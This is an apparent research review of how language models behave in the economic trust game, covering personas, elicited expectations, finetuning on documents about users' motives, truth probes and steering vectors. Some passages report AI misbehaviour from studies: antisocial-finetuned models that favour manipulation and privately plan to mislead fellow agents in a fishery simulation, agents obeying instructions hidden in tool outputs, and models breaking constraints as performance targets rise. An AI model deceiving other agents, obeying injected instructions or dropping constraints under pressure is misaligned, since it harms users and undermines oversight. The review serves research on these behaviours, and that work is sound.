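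Generosity could still explain GPT-4's choice. The other player got at least $10 if GPT-4 trusted him and nothing if it didn't, whereas the gamble involved no second person. GPT-4 had given money freely to strangers in the earlier game, so it may have chosen to trust the player for his benefit. A fairer comparison would include a passive recipient in the gamble, as Bohnet and Zeckhauser's experiment did.

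### The repeated game

Xie and colleagues also paired personas for repeated games and looked for three patterns they had found in records of human play. In those records, the trustee usually returned more than the trustor had sent, the share returned stayed fairly stable, and the amounts did not fluctuate often. Of 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas, 14 showed the first pattern, 14 the second and all 16 the third. For GPT-3.5, an older model, the numbers were 10, 9 and 7.

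A trustee can produce these patterns simply by always returning half of what it receives, which gives the trustor $1.50 for every dollar sent. In one of the GPT-4 games, the trustor sent $7 and got back $10.50, then sent $8 and got back $12.

A harder test would be whether trustors send less as the last round approaches, as the more sophisticated players did in Xiang and colleagues' study. The prompts did not include the number of rounds, so the models could not have prepared for the last one.

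### How much models expect trustees to return

A trustor's choice depends on generosity and attitudes to risk as well as expectations. In *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026) tried to measure the expectations separately. They showed a model the results of five trust games and asked what share of the money the next trustee would return. They then used the model's answer to generate five new results, showed it the new results, and asked again, repeating this 30 times.

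Each repetition weakens the influence of the starting figures. Suppose a model's initial expectation is that trustees return 40%, and that this expectation carries as much weight as evidence about 25 dollars. The five transfers in each batch add up to 75 dollars after tripling. If the first batch shows returns of 90%, the model should answer

(0.40 × 25 + 0.90 × 75) / 100 = 0.775.

Without random variation, the researchers would generate the next batch with returns of 77.5%, and the model's answer would fall to about 68%, then 61%, and eventually approach 40%. Yan and colleagues ran 270 such chains for each model, starting from nine different return rates. The method probably estimates the average of a model's expectations better than their spread. If a model always gives its best estimate instead of sampling from the full range, the resulting distribution will be too narrow.

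Researchers tested 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 came closest to the human distribution, which had a mean of 0.372. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence from that distribution was 0.130, where zero means the two are identical. The newer GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok-4.1-Fast predicted that trustees would return less than people do. The distributions for some other models had two separate peaks, as if the models switched between two predictions of how trustees behave.

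The human distribution describes what trustees returned, not what people expected them to return. Its standard deviation of 0.114 is too small for individual trustees, who often return nothing or a great deal, so it probably describes the averages of whole experiments. GPT-4.1's closeness to this distribution shows that the model predicts typical results well, but not that it is as optimistic or suspicious as a typical trustor.

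Yan and colleagues tested whether these expectations were related to behaviour by having GPT-4.1 play as trustee. Its own expectations predicted its repayments better than the human distribution did, with correlations of 0.823 and 0.817 respectively. This is some evidence that the method measures something relevant to the model's choices, but the difference is tiny. The test also concerns repayment, so it does not show how much GPT-5.2 would send as a trustor.

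### More human-like expectations and safety risk

Yan and colleagues also compared their results with a benchmark that scores how risky a model's answers are in scenarios involving public safety and national security. Models whose expectations were closer to the human distribution tended to have worse risk scores (the correlation between distance from the human distribution and risk was −0.58, p = 0.039).

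This finding is exploratory. Yan and colleagues tried three benchmarks, and the other two, which measure instruction following and users' preferences between answers, showed no significant relation. Correcting for three tests would raise the p-value from 0.039 to about 0.12. A correlation of −0.58 with the uncorrected p-value corresponds to about 13 models, not 20, so some models were probably missing from the comparison. The researchers say they found no broad or robust pattern.

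Even a reliable correlation would not show that human-like expectations make a model dangerous, because developers change many things between model generations. If newer models have had more safety training and also happen to predict lower returns, the two measures would be correlated without either affecting the other.

### The games are in the training data

Economists have published the rules of the trust game and its average results many times, and a language model's training data probably includes many of these accounts. Xie and colleagues' prompt gives the trustor 10 dollars and triples the transfer, as standard descriptions of the game do. In their discussion of limitations, they say that such games simplify real situations, but they do not consider whether the models had been trained on the published results.

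The problem may be worse for elicited expectations. Yan and colleagues asked the models to imagine being a behavioural economics researcher studying an experiment with these rules. A model that had learned the published average of 37% could simply recall it and give a very human-like answer. The five examples in each prompt do not prevent this, because the method deliberately reduces their influence.

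Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, studied models' trust in humans without using the trust game. Their first scenario, which is common in research on trust, was about an employee's trust in a senior manager. The models might have been repeating published findings, so Lerman and Dover added four scenarios in which the model chose the size of a loan, the size of a donation, the length of a guided trip, or the number of hours to leave children with a babysitter.

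The descriptions varied the person's competence, benevolence and integrity, along with age, gender and religion. Lerman and Dover ran 43,200 simulations with five models, including GPT-5, and gave the same scenarios to 1,000 people. Both the models and the human participants generally gave more to people described as having better qualities. The pattern continued in the new scenarios, so the models were not just repeating studies of managers. They could still have learned it from many other texts, such as those in which parents prefer honest babysitters.

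The models' decisions followed the descriptions much more closely than people's did. In the babysitter scenario, the correlation between integrity and the hours chosen was 0.66 to 0.86 for the models, compared with 0.43 for people. In the donation scenario, the three qualities explained almost none of the variation in people's decisions.

Part of this difference comes from the design. Each human answer came from a different person, while Lerman and Dover ran each model many times. They acknowledge that this makes the comparison harder to interpret.

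People who rated someone as competent also tended to rate them as kind and honest. The models kept the three qualities more separate, which is closer to the textbook theory of trust than to human judgement. Lerman and Dover suggest that the models may be consistently turning descriptions into ratings instead of forming beliefs as people do. Several models also offered much larger loans to some groups, including about $5,000 more to men, while people's biases were weaker and less consistent.

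Recall is easier to detect when a change in the rules makes the familiar answer wrong. If the experimenter reduces each transfer by 10% instead of tripling it, the trustor loses money even if the trustee returns everything, so a self-interested player should send nothing. A model that still sent about half, and explained that it hoped to profit from what the trustee returned, would probably be repeating the usual result from memory.

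### How much the personas contribute

Xie and colleagues used personas to reflect the variety of people in human experiments. But nearly all the examples they give are admirable, including a compassionate children's doctor, a police officer with a strong sense of justice, and a warm, outgoing chef who loves hosting dinner parties. A model that plays such characters convincingly will tend to be generous, which may help explain why GPT-4 gave away so much when the recipient couldn't return anything.

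The personas also weaken any comparison of individual differences. When a model sends $10 as one character and $5 as another, the difference comes at least partly from the descriptions the experimenters supplied.

Descriptions of the partner affect models too. GPT-4 sent 55 cents more than usual to a player described as female and 21 cents less to one described as male. In a second experiment, Yan and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 to predict what a trustee would return to trustors with different reputations. In their fitted model, a trustor low in both warmth and competence gets back 18% of the tripled money, compared with 20% for one who is only competent, 35% for one who is only warm, and 45% for one who is both.

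Warmth and competence also predicted most of the variation between more realistic figures, such as doctors and celebrities. But GPT-4.1 supplied both the ratings and the predictions, so this mainly shows that its answers were consistent with each other, and doesn't show that people would treat these trustors the same way.

A persona can make a model's answers more varied without making them more accurate. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this by recording how 391 people in the UK changed their views on three topics after reading online comments. Six models then simulated each person from a description of their demographics and personality.

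Adding these descriptions had no consistent effect on accuracy. All six models, including GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's more recent Claude Opus 4.6, failed to reproduce a person's final opinion when they weren't given the person's actual starting opinion. With the starting opinion, five of the six showed no significant overall bias, but the models still changed their answers more often than people did, and by smaller amounts. These results may not hold in the trust game, which involves transfers of money rather than opinions about social topics. Researchers could easily apply the same method there by collecting real trustors' descriptions and choices, then testing whether a model given the description predicts the choice.

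### Written reasoning as evidence

Xie and colleagues relied on the models' written reasoning to rule out that the models sent random amounts. The reasoning differed between games in sensible ways. GPT-4 wrote about putting faith in people when the trustee could return money, and about fairness and kindness when the trustee could not.

Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, objected that such text is not a reliable guide to why a model acts as it does, citing research in which models' explanations did not match their decisions. A sensible explanation shows that the text is consistent with the amount. The model may have written a plausible story for its character and then chosen an amount to suit it, or the same features of the prompt may have influenced both the text and the amount.

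Asking models for their reasoning can also contribute to the behaviour. Long and Teplica had models play a public goods game, in which players contribute to a shared pot that grows before they divide it equally. The researchers told each model that it was playing either another AI or a copy of itself. In the first study, where models wrote reasons before each choice, what they were told about their partner changed average contributions by up to 4 points out of 10. When the researchers reworded the prompts, stopped repeating the rules and no longer asked for reasons, most of the differences became much smaller. They made all three changes at once, so the effect of the reasoning alone is unclear.

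Researchers can also test a model's explanations by asking it for predictions before it plays. In *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?*, Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) asked three open models how traits such as age, education and openness would affect trust. The models then played the trust game as 50 personas with different traits. Guohao Li worked on both this study and the one by Xie and colleagues.

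The match between predicted and actual rankings varied widely. Models correctly predicted that more open personas would send more, but they tended to predict the effect of education in the wrong direction. When they ranked traits by their effect on trust in general, the median correlation across traits was between 0.49 and 0.80, depending on the model. Describing the game first did not improve the match overall. When asked for predictions in dollars, the models greatly exaggerated the effects of some traits.

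Mannekote and colleagues also gave the models their own predictions to read before playing. This made two Llama models more consistent but made Gemma 2 less consistent. When the researchers supplied altered predictions instead, the models often failed to follow them. In repeated games against a trustee who always returned the same sum, most models predicted their own transfers less accurately the further ahead they forecast. The researchers suggest that newer models trained to reason at length might be more consistent, but did not test any.

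Researchers could test whether a model's written reasoning causes its choice by editing the reasoning. If a model writes that the trustee seems unreliable, they could change "unreliable" to "reliable" and let the model continue. If the model still transferred the same amount, that would suggest the sentence had little influence. Experiments that retrain models or examine their internal states offer more direct evidence.

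### Questionnaires, investments and persuasion

If models had a general disposition to trust, different measures of it should rise and fall together. Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, using GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. In each experiment, two copies of the same model played trustor and trustee. The researchers tried to build trust through friendly conversation, a prewritten friendly exchange, or an instruction telling the trustor about an existing relationship.

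The researchers then measured trust in three ways. The trustor answered 18 questions from a psychological scale designed for close relationships, decided how much to invest in 36 versions of an investment game, and responded to arguments against its original answers to disputed questions. The researchers treated persuasion as a measure of trust because a trustor that relies too much on its partner may accept poor arguments.

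A few friendly messages raised GPT-4o's and Gemini's stated trust in their partner. All the methods of building trust made the models easier to persuade with the same arguments. The effect on investments was different, and friendly conversation made DeepSeek invest less when the sums were large. Across the methods, questionnaire answers had either little correlation or a strong negative correlation with the other measures.

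Buyl and colleagues suspect that the stated trust comes mainly from sycophancy, a tendency to say what the other party wants to hear. Sycophancy could also explain why the models were easier to persuade, since giving way in an argument can be another form of agreeableness. The results therefore leave open which measure captures trust, though they show that researchers cannot substitute one for another.

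Glaeser and colleagues found that people's answers and actions can also diverge. But the comparison is loose, because they correlated answers with actions across individuals, whereas Buyl and colleagues correlated the effects of different prompts. A closer parallel would be an experiment in which researchers befriend people before the game and check whether their answers and transfers increase together.

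### Imaginary money

In all of these experiments, the model could not spend its winnings or miss the money it lost. Human participants in economic experiments usually receive real payments, and Johnson and Mislin found that they send less when a choice might not count toward their payment.

Buyl and colleagues varied the imaginary stakes by offering budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. Without any attempt to build trust, Gemini invested an average of 58% of the smallest budget, 42% of the middle one and 33% of the largest. GPT-4o's average fell only from 79% to 71%, and DeepSeek invested 75% of both the smallest and the largest. Some models therefore invest a smaller share when the possible loss is larger, but this does not mean that they have anything to lose, since a novelist can also make a character more careful with $100,000 than with $10.

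Xie and colleagues reduced the stakes further in their repeated game by telling the trustor at the start of each new round that its earlier earnings were gone. A better experiment would give the agent something to lose by letting it lend another agent some of the computing time it needs for its own task. Researchers could then compare how much it lends with how much it sends when the dollars are imaginary and the odds are the same.

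## Changing what language models learn and reading their internal states

If a researcher tells a language model that its partner is dishonest, the model will probably send less money. This doesn't show whether the model now predicts a smaller return or is playing the role that the prompt suggests.

Researchers can change what a model has learned before the game, then give it a neutral prompt to test what causes its behaviour. They can also read or alter the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text, to find out whether anything inside it corresponds to a belief about its partner.

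### Teaching a model why people use AI

In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) used both methods on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. They finetuned it, or trained it further, on synthetic documents about why people use AI assistants. Another language model wrote four versions of each document, based on 1,625 scenarios from public reports of AI use.

The versions differ in the motive they attribute to most users. In the prosocial version, users want to help others, and in the antisocial version they want to exploit them. In the other two, users pursue their own legitimate goals or just want to finish the task. One article describes a product manager who uses an assistant to draft a strategy document. In the antisocial version he misrepresents the project to win a bigger budget, while in the task version he only wants to meet a deadline. The genre, the names and the planned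 length are the same.

Kumar and colleagues trained three copies of the model on each set, which contained 12,358 documents, or about 11 million words. Any finetuning can change how a model plays. Because the sets were matched, a difference between the prosocial and antisocial copies is much more likely to come from the motives than is a difference between either of them and the original model.

After training, the antisocial copies endorsed 98% of the claims that users mostly exploit others, compared with 7% for the original model. Their trust in people in general also fell, from 4.0 to 1.7 on a five-point questionnaire, although the training documents were only about users of AI.

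### What the model represents as true

A finetuned model might repeat the answers it learned while representing them internally as false. To check for this, Kumar and colleagues used a truth probe, a direction in the model's activations that separates true statements from false ones. They found the direction in the original model using statements about cities and Spanish–English translations, together with their negations. Including the negations kept the probe from just detecting the word "not".

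They then applied the same direction to the finetuned models, where it still worked well on new statements about cities and translations. In the median model, a randomly chosen true statement scored higher than a randomly chosen false one 96% of the time. In each group of models, the account of users from the group's own training documents also received higher truth scores than the other three accounts. Negating the claims lowered the score of the account a model was trained on, relative to the others, in all 12 models.

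This is better evidence of a belief than the models' answers alone, because nobody trained the probe on claims about users. But the belief is about users in general. Kumar and colleagues took these readings while the models processed single statements, not while the models decided how much to send, so the readings do not show that the belief was active during the game or determined the transfer.

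### Forecasts and transfers

The models then played Xie and colleagues' version of the trust game as the trustor. In a separate prompt, Kumar and colleagues asked each model to predict how much it would get back if it sent all 10 dollars. Without information about the trustee's past behaviour, the prosocial copies predicted higher returns than the antisocial ones and sent more to people and AI users.

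The comparison with the original model is harder to explain. The table shows average expected returns and transfers in dollars.

| Trustee | Original: expected | Original: sent | Antisocial: expected | Antisocial: sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 11.30 | 1.54 | 9.73 | 3.47 |
| User of an AI assistant | 10.60 | 0.42 | 7.04 | 3.01 |
| AI agent | 14.48 | 1.04 | 8.83 | 5.29 |

The original model predicted a profit from all three trustees but sent very little. The antisocial copies predicted a loss from all three but sent more than the original. The prosocial copies also sent more, so both kinds of training raised transfers, even though one of them lowered trust on the questionnaire.

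Generosity may explain part of the increase in transfers in the trust game. When the recipient could not return anything, the original model gave nothing, while the three antisocial copies gave a person $3.02 on average, more than the $1.93 by which their transfers to a person rose in the trust game. However, the copies differed greatly in how much they gave, and they gave an AI user only $0.87 on average, too little to explain the rise in their transfers to an AI user.

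Forecasts also did not fully explain transfers when the models saw a record of the trustee's last ten exchanges with other players. When the record showed generous returns from an AI user, the prosocial and antisocial copies both expected about $15 back from $10, but the prosocial copies sent about $8.60 and the antisocial copies sent $3.66. The antisocial copies therefore held money back for some reason other than a low forecast. They may have disliked the risk of relying on the trustee, or been unwilling to benefit him.

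After seeing three exchanges in which a person had returned little, both the prosocial and antisocial copies sent nothing. After ten such exchanges, the antisocial copies still sent almost nothing, but the prosocial copies sent $4.30. More evidence of exploitation should not make a trustor send more money, so the longer record may have affected the prosocial copies in some way unrelated to their opinion of the person.

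### The same record from a person and a device

Kumar and colleagues also ran a random-device control, in which they showed the models the same amounts sent and returned but said that a random device had decided the returns. Any money the device did not return still went to the other player, so generosity towards that player cannot easily explain a difference between the two conditions. The table shows average transfers in dollars after ten exchanges. The last two rows show control models that Kumar and colleagues trained to test other explanations.

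| Training | Good record: person | Good record: device | Poor record: person | Poor record: device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original) | 6.2 | 5.1 | 3.9 | 3.6 |
| Prosocial | 8.6 | 8.9 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Antisocial | 7.3 | 9.0 | 0.1 | 7.2 |
| Antisocial, regenerated documents | 8.0 | 9.7 | 2.1 | 9.4 |
| Documents about misaligned AI | 7.8 | 7.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 |

After a poor record, the antisocial copies sent $0.08 to a person and $7.19 to a device, while the original model made almost no distinction between the two. Simple caution about money would have lowered both amounts. The antisocial copies' distinction therefore seems to come from what they learned about people.

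The difference in transfers may still not reflect betrayal aversion. The $7.19 sent to the device is surprising, because a trustor that cared about its earnings would send nothing to a device that had returned so little. The model may have assumed that a person's past behavior is evidence of his character, but that a random device's past draws are no guide to the next one. It would then have expected more from the device, which would explain why it sent the device more. Bohnet and Zeckhauser avoided this problem by making the unknown probability the same in both conditions, whereas Kumar and colleagues matched only the records. Telling the models that the person and the device had the same odds would be a better test.

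Kumar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, the Allen Institute for AI's fully open OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. The antisocial copies of OLMo also sent more to a device than to a person after a poor record, but the gap was smaller ($3.50 against $1.50).

Antisocial training lowered Qwen's transfers to the person but raised its transfers to the device above those of the prosocial copies. OLMo's prosocial copies sent the device $6.50, compared with $3.50 from its antisocial copies, so OLMo did not show this reversal.

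OLMo also differed from Qwen when there was no record. Its antisocial copies sent a person $1.10, the original model sent $2.30, and its prosocial copies sent $3.40. But the antisocial copies expected slightly more back than the prosocial ones ($13.20 against $12.60). Training on descriptions of users lowered transfers relative to the prosocial copies in both models, but it lowered the amount they expected back only in Qwen.

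### Other explanations for the change

The antisocial documents might have worked because they described AI assistants that help people do harm, and the model learned to imitate them. Kumar and colleagues therefore regenerated the documents with instructions not to describe how assistants behave. The new set still contained some of these descriptions, but far fewer. Models trained on the new set still endorsed the antisocial claims and reported very little trust in AI users.

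However, their transfers changed considerably. They sent $5.14 to a person with no record, compared with $3.47 for the first antisocial copies. They gave $9.39 to a person who could not return anything. By Cox's subtraction method, none of the $5.14 reflects an expectation of return. The two figures come from different versions of the questions, so the comparison is only approximate.

For another control, models learned from documents about misaligned AI (AI that acts against people's interests). These models endorsed only 8% of the antisocial claims about users, but they expected a person to return $7.52, less than the antisocial copies expected. A model can therefore forecast a low return without believing that most users exploit others.

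The mood of the training text alone had some effect on how much a model sent. Kumar and colleagues trained a model on sad accounts of misfortunes that were nobody's fault, such as a frost destroying an orchard. It sent less than the original model (about $2.50 compared with $3.50 in another set of questions), though it expected the same return and did not see users as manipulative.

The models endorsed 64% of the antisocial claims when antisocial documents made up only 1% of the training text (about 130 documents), compared with 13% after training on ordinary web text alone.

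The researchers also changed the models' activations directly. Limiting how far the finetuned models could drift from the usual character of an AI assistant widened the gap between prosocial and antisocial transfers from $1.77 to $2.26. Adding or subtracting a direction associated with negative emotions, by amounts roughly within the range in which the models naturally differed, changed transfers by at most $0.13. Much larger changes had bigger effects but pushed the activations far outside their normal range. These results make it unlikely that persona drift or this emotion direction explains the whole effect.

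A more serious problem is that the antisocial training changed the models' own behavior as well as their view of others. Their average score on an alignment test fell from 84 to 23 out of 100, and they chose the manipulative option in 96% of the situations tested, compared with 22% for the original model.

The same was true in a simulated fishery, where five agents shared a lake whose remaining stock doubled every month, up to 100 tons. Groups of five original models sustained the fishery for all 12 months. When an antisocial model replaced one member, none of the 15 groups lasted that long, and in every run the antisocial model privately planned in its first month to mislead the others. With a prosocial replacement, 14 of 15 groups survived. The antisocial model in the trust game may therefore be distrustful, exploitative, or both, though exploitation alone would not explain why it sent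 $7.19 to a device that rarely paid.

### How the models do on the five tests

The antisocial Qwen copies provisionally pass the random-device test because they treat a person and a device with the same record very differently. However, they may have expected different returns from the two. After a poor record, the original model's transfers to the person and the device differed by only 29 cents, which gives little reason to think it passes.

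The evidence that the models respond to motives is partial. After ten generous exchanges, the antisocial copies sent $7.26 to a person and $3.66 to an AI user with the same record. Training had attributed bad motives specifically to AI users, so the copies seem to be responding to motives. But the label "AI user" might lower transfers merely through its bad associations, so a stricter test would vary the motives of an individual trustee.

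In a related experiment, the antisocial copies read bad intentions into 78% of harmless requests, while no other version did so for more than 2%. Showing the antisocial copies a user's earlier requests did not change how they judged ambiguous ones. But they already judged 99% of ambiguous requests to be ill-intended without any history, so a bad history could hardly have made them more suspicious.

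The experiment leaves open whether the models can predict a trustee's behavior in new situations. They applied what they had read about AI users to a game that does not involve using AI, but nobody told them that the trustee's incentives had changed and then asked for a new forecast. The experiment also gives no evidence that the models had a stake of their own, because the dollars were imaginary. It does not test how they respond to betrayal, because the records described only how the trustee had treated other players.

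### Steering trust and steering generosity

Steering means adding a chosen vector, or list of numbers, to a model's activations while it runs:

new activation = old activation + strength × steering vector.

Changing the sign of the vector's strength makes it push the model in the opposite direction. The vector does not change the model's parameters, so researchers can compare the same model with and without it.

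In *TrustMI*, Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) used steering to change how far assistants rely on what users tell them. Following the management scholar Roger Mayer, they defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions. For example, a user might say that he has backed up his files and ask how to erase his disk. A trusting reply gives the steps, while a distrusting one adds a check of the backup first. Both replies help the user, so distrust here does not mean refusal.

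The researchers used 2,000 similar conversations to learn steering vectors for six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Another language model judged that, in new conversations, positive steering made the replies more trusting and negative steering made them less so.

The vectors also affected agents that use software tools. In one benchmark, attackers hide instructions, such as an order to transfer money, in the data a tool returns. Negative steering reduced the success rate of these attacks on Qwen3.5-27B from 34% to 7%. It worked only when Lasnier and colleagues applied it to the tool's output as well as the user's messages.

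This is good evidence that the vectors control how much a model relies on what it reads, but weaker evidence that they control trust in a person, since vectors learned from users' claims also worked on tool outputs. Positive steering also made models more likely to leak documents when someone asked for them, but no more likely to commit blackmail, which nobody had requested. The vectors may control something like readiness to go along with a claim or request.

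Lasnier and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors could also capture doubt or sycophancy, although the vectors are nearly unrelated in direction to published ones for sycophancy and refusal. The researchers learned separate vectors for the user's message and the assistant's reply. The two sets had similar effects but did not closely resemble each other, so there may be no single "trust direction".

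Steering can raise transfers in the trust game without targeting trust. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a vector derived from the dictator game, in which one player decides how much to give and the other can only accept. In the trust game, the model sent 16.4% of its endowment without steering, 43.2% when the researchers added the vector, and 2.8% when they subtracted it. The vector may have changed the model's generosity, its forecast of the return, or both. Researchers could test this by asking the model to forecast the return at each steering strength, and by checking whether steering changes transfers more when the trustee can return money than when he cannot.

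Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, built separate vectors for a model's own behaviour and for its expectations of others, and found them partly distinct. This fits the finding that training can change forecasts and transfers by different amounts, or in opposite directions. They also found that steering sometimes changed a model's stated reasons and its choices in different ways, which is further evidence that the stated reasons may not show what caused the choice.

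### A direction for the concept of trust

Other researchers have looked at how a model represents trust between two characters. Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models*, used GPT-J-6B, a small open model from 2021. They had GPT-4o write one-line stories about Katherine and Alice, two software engineers on the same team. In 100 of the stories Katherine trusts Alice, and in another 100 she does not. GPT-J read them all, and the researchers calculated

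trust direction = average activation for trust stories − average activation for distrust stories.

They built directions for other concepts, such as Alice's competence and reliability, in the same way. They measured how closely each one matched the trust direction using cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. To decide what counted as a close match, they compared 60 general concepts, mostly emotions and attitudes, with one another. About a fifth of the pairs had a similarity above 0.6, so they used 0.6 as the threshold.

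The concepts came from Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory of trust and four others. Marsh's theory treats trust as a quantity a program can compute. Mayer's concerns ability, benevolence and integrity. McAllister's distinguishes trust based on competence from trust based on emotional bonds, and McKnight's concerns trust between people who have just met.

| Theory | Average similarity to trust | Concepts above 0.6 | Share above 0.6 |
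|---|---|---|---|
| Castelfranchi and Falcone | 0.73 | 8 of 10 | 80% |
| Marsh | 0.70 | 7 of 9 | 78% |
| McAllister | 0.67 | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| McKnight | 0.66 | 5 of 6 | 83% |
| Mayer | 0.45 | 5 of 9 | 56% |

Debnath and colleagues concluded that GPT-J's representation of trust is closest to Castelfranchi and Falcone's theory, which has the highest average and the most concepts above the threshold. But that theory also has the most concepts overall, which makes a high count easier to reach. By the share of concepts above the threshold, four of the five theories are almost tied, with McKnight's slightly ahead.

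Mayer's theory comes last mainly because of two concepts, risk (−0.85) and benevolence (−0.14). Without them, its average would be 0.72. The risk stories were about Katherine taking a risk to help Alice, whereas Mayer meant the risk that a trustor accepts by depending on someone. The result for benevolence is also suspicious, because the similarity for Alice's cooperation, a closely related idea, was 0.90. The measure may reflect details of how GPT-4o wrote each set of stories, so the −0.14 doesn't show that the model separates trust from goodwill, which would contradict Baier's view.

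Even a reliable version of this measure would show only that the model associates trust with certain other concepts. GPT-J processed text about Katherine's trust and made no decision that depended on anyone. A model can represent a character's trust without sharing it, just as a person can understand that Othello trusts Iago without trusting Iago. *Do You Trust Me?* (2026) examines a different representation, that of the trustworthiness of online information, and how it relates to fairness, certainty and accountability.

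To find a state of trusting, researchers would need to read the model's activations while it was deciding about its own partner. They could then steer the model along the direction they found in those activations and check whether its forecasts and transfers changed for that partner but not for a slot machine.

### Comparing model activations with brain recordings

To compare such a state with human brain activity, researchers would need to give the model and the person the same rounds and take measurements at the same stages. They would compare activations just before the model's choice with scans from just before the person's choice, and activations after the outcome with scans from after the outcome. Activations recorded while a model processes a story about two colleagues have no counterpart in a scan of someone waiting to be repaid.

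Qwen3-32B has 64 layers with thousands of activations in each, so one of them is even more likely to match a brain signal by chance than in Wu and colleagues' networks. Researchers would have to choose a layer before testing the match in a second group of people.

Instead of fitting the activations to the scans, researchers can compare patterns of similarity. They measure how much the model's activations differ between each pair of partners, do the same for people's brain activity in one region, and test whether the two sets of differences match. Four partners, such as a generous person, a greedy person and two devices with the same records, give only six pairs, which is too few for a reliable result, while 20 partners give 190.

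The task's wording alone could produce a match, because the brain and the model would both respond differently to the words "person" and "device" even if neither player trusted anyone. To control for this, researchers could describe the partners in several ways and have people and models read the same descriptions without making a decision.

Kumar and colleagues' finetuned models would be useful here because they share an architecture and differ mainly in what they learned about people. If the models' activations correspond to human beliefs about partners, the antisocial models should match the brain activity of distrustful people better than the prosocial models do, and the reverse should hold for trusting people. If all the models matched everyone equally well, it would probably be because the models and people read the same text or followed the same rules.

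## Whether learned trust is evidence of aligned values

*AI Agents Learn to Trust* calls trust a cornerstone of human morality. It presents agents that learn, out of self-interest, to send money in the trust game as a step towards AI "whose values are aligned with human values".

In a press release, INFORMS (2024), the society that publishes *Management Science*, promoted Wu and colleagues' networks in similar terms. It announced that AI agents can build trust "like that of humans" and quoted Yan Wu as saying that AI can "foster trust the same way humans do". But Wu and colleagues trained the agents only by having them play one another, so no agent could trust a person or earn a person's trust during training.

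Neither source spells out an argument from trust to values, but one would need roughly these premises:

1. The agent acts in the trust game as trusting people do.
2. An agent that acts this way has learned trust.
3. Trust is part of human morality.
4. An agent that has learned part of human morality has values closer to human values.

### An argument with two meanings of trust

The claim about behaviour is only roughly true, because the learner in *Towards Machines that Trust* sends everything or nothing and, unlike people, would treat a person and a random device the same way.

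Even a close match would show that the agent has learned trust only if trust is defined broadly, as in Gambetta's account, which requires only a high enough estimate of the partner's reliability. It is hard to see why trust in that sense should be part of morality, since a bookmaker also needs good estimates of what other people will do. Trust has more obvious moral weight on accounts such as Baier's, which involve confidence in another person's goodwill, but the simulated learner does not meet those. The argument therefore has to use the broad definition to show that the agent trusts, then switch to a narrower one to show that its trust is moral.

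The last premise is also doubtful, because whether an agent's trust brings its values closer to human ones depends on what else it values. For example, a burglar who trusts his lookout has something in common with honest people, but his trust mostly makes him better at burglary.

### Changing the odds of repayment

In the favourable condition of Nobandegani and colleagues' simulation, the trustee had a 50% chance of returning everything he received (α₀ = 1, p₀ = 0.5), and the agent learned to send its whole stake. If that chance were only 30%, the average return on each dollar sent (α₀p₀K) would fall from $1.50 to $0.90, and the agent would learn to send nothing.

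The agent tries to end the round with as much money as possible, whether it sends everything or nothing. Only the trustee differs between the two cases, so the amount sent is not evidence of whether the agent has human values.

An agent that had already trained at the better odds would not stop transferring money immediately. If it had made 1,000 full transfers and been repaid for half of them, it would make about 5,000 more at the new rate, losing about $5,000, before its estimate of the repayment rate fell below the break-even point of one third. The delay comes from averaging over a long record, though an observer might mistake it for loyalty. After only 100 earlier transfers, it would take about 500 more.

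Now suppose a woman plays with her brother and values each dollar he ends up with at 20 cents of her own. If he repays with probability p, sending $10 is worth

30p + 0.2 × 30(1 − p) = 6 + 24p dollars

to her. That exceeds the $10 she could keep whenever p is above 1/6. At a repayment rate of 30% she still sends the money, knowing that she will lose a dollar on average, because she cares what happens to him. She also has a limit, as most people do. Her concern for him lowers the odds at which she stops from 1/3 to 1/6, and an experimenter could measure that difference.

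*A Predictive Strategy for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2020) draws a similar distinction for a program that plays a game in which each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The program starts cooperating and gets other strategies to cooperate too, which can look "morally good", but it would not start cooperating if the payoffs made mutual cooperation a bad deal.

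Researchers can put similar pressure on language models. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (2026) tested models that made economic decisions under constraints. As performance targets rose, some models began to violate constraints they had followed before, while others still complied. Compliance under a hard target is better evidence that a model holds a value than compliance under an easy one, where breaking the rules would gain it little.

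### Trusting and being trustworthy

People who let an AI system handle their money or private information need it to be trustworthy, which is different from how readily it trusts others. Nobandegani and colleagues' agent plays only the trustor, so it never decides whether to return someone else's money. The agents in Zheng and colleagues' simulation play both roles, but they repay because repayment brings further transfers. This resembles Hardin's encapsulated interest, and it doesn't protect the partner once the relationship stops being profitable for the agent.

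An agent can also be much more trusting than trustworthy. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) finetuned two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4o, each on 400 worked examples from a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first. One copy's examples showed choices that maximised the player's own expected earnings. The other's showed choices that gave equal weight to those earnings and to what the player would earn if its opponent acted the same way, an idea based on Immanuel Kant's ethics.

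Both copies then played six trust games in which the trustor either sent a fixed sum or kept it, and the trustee either shared the proceeds or kept them. The table compares their average choices with those of the original model and of 112 people in an earlier experiment.

| Player | Sent money as trustor | Returned money as trustee |
|---|---|---|
| People | 44% | 33% |
| Original GPT-4o | 97% | 95% |
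| Self-interested copy | 100% | 55% |
| Moral copy | 99% | 88% |

The self-interested copy was the most trusting player when measured by transfers alone, but as trustee it kept the money almost half the time.

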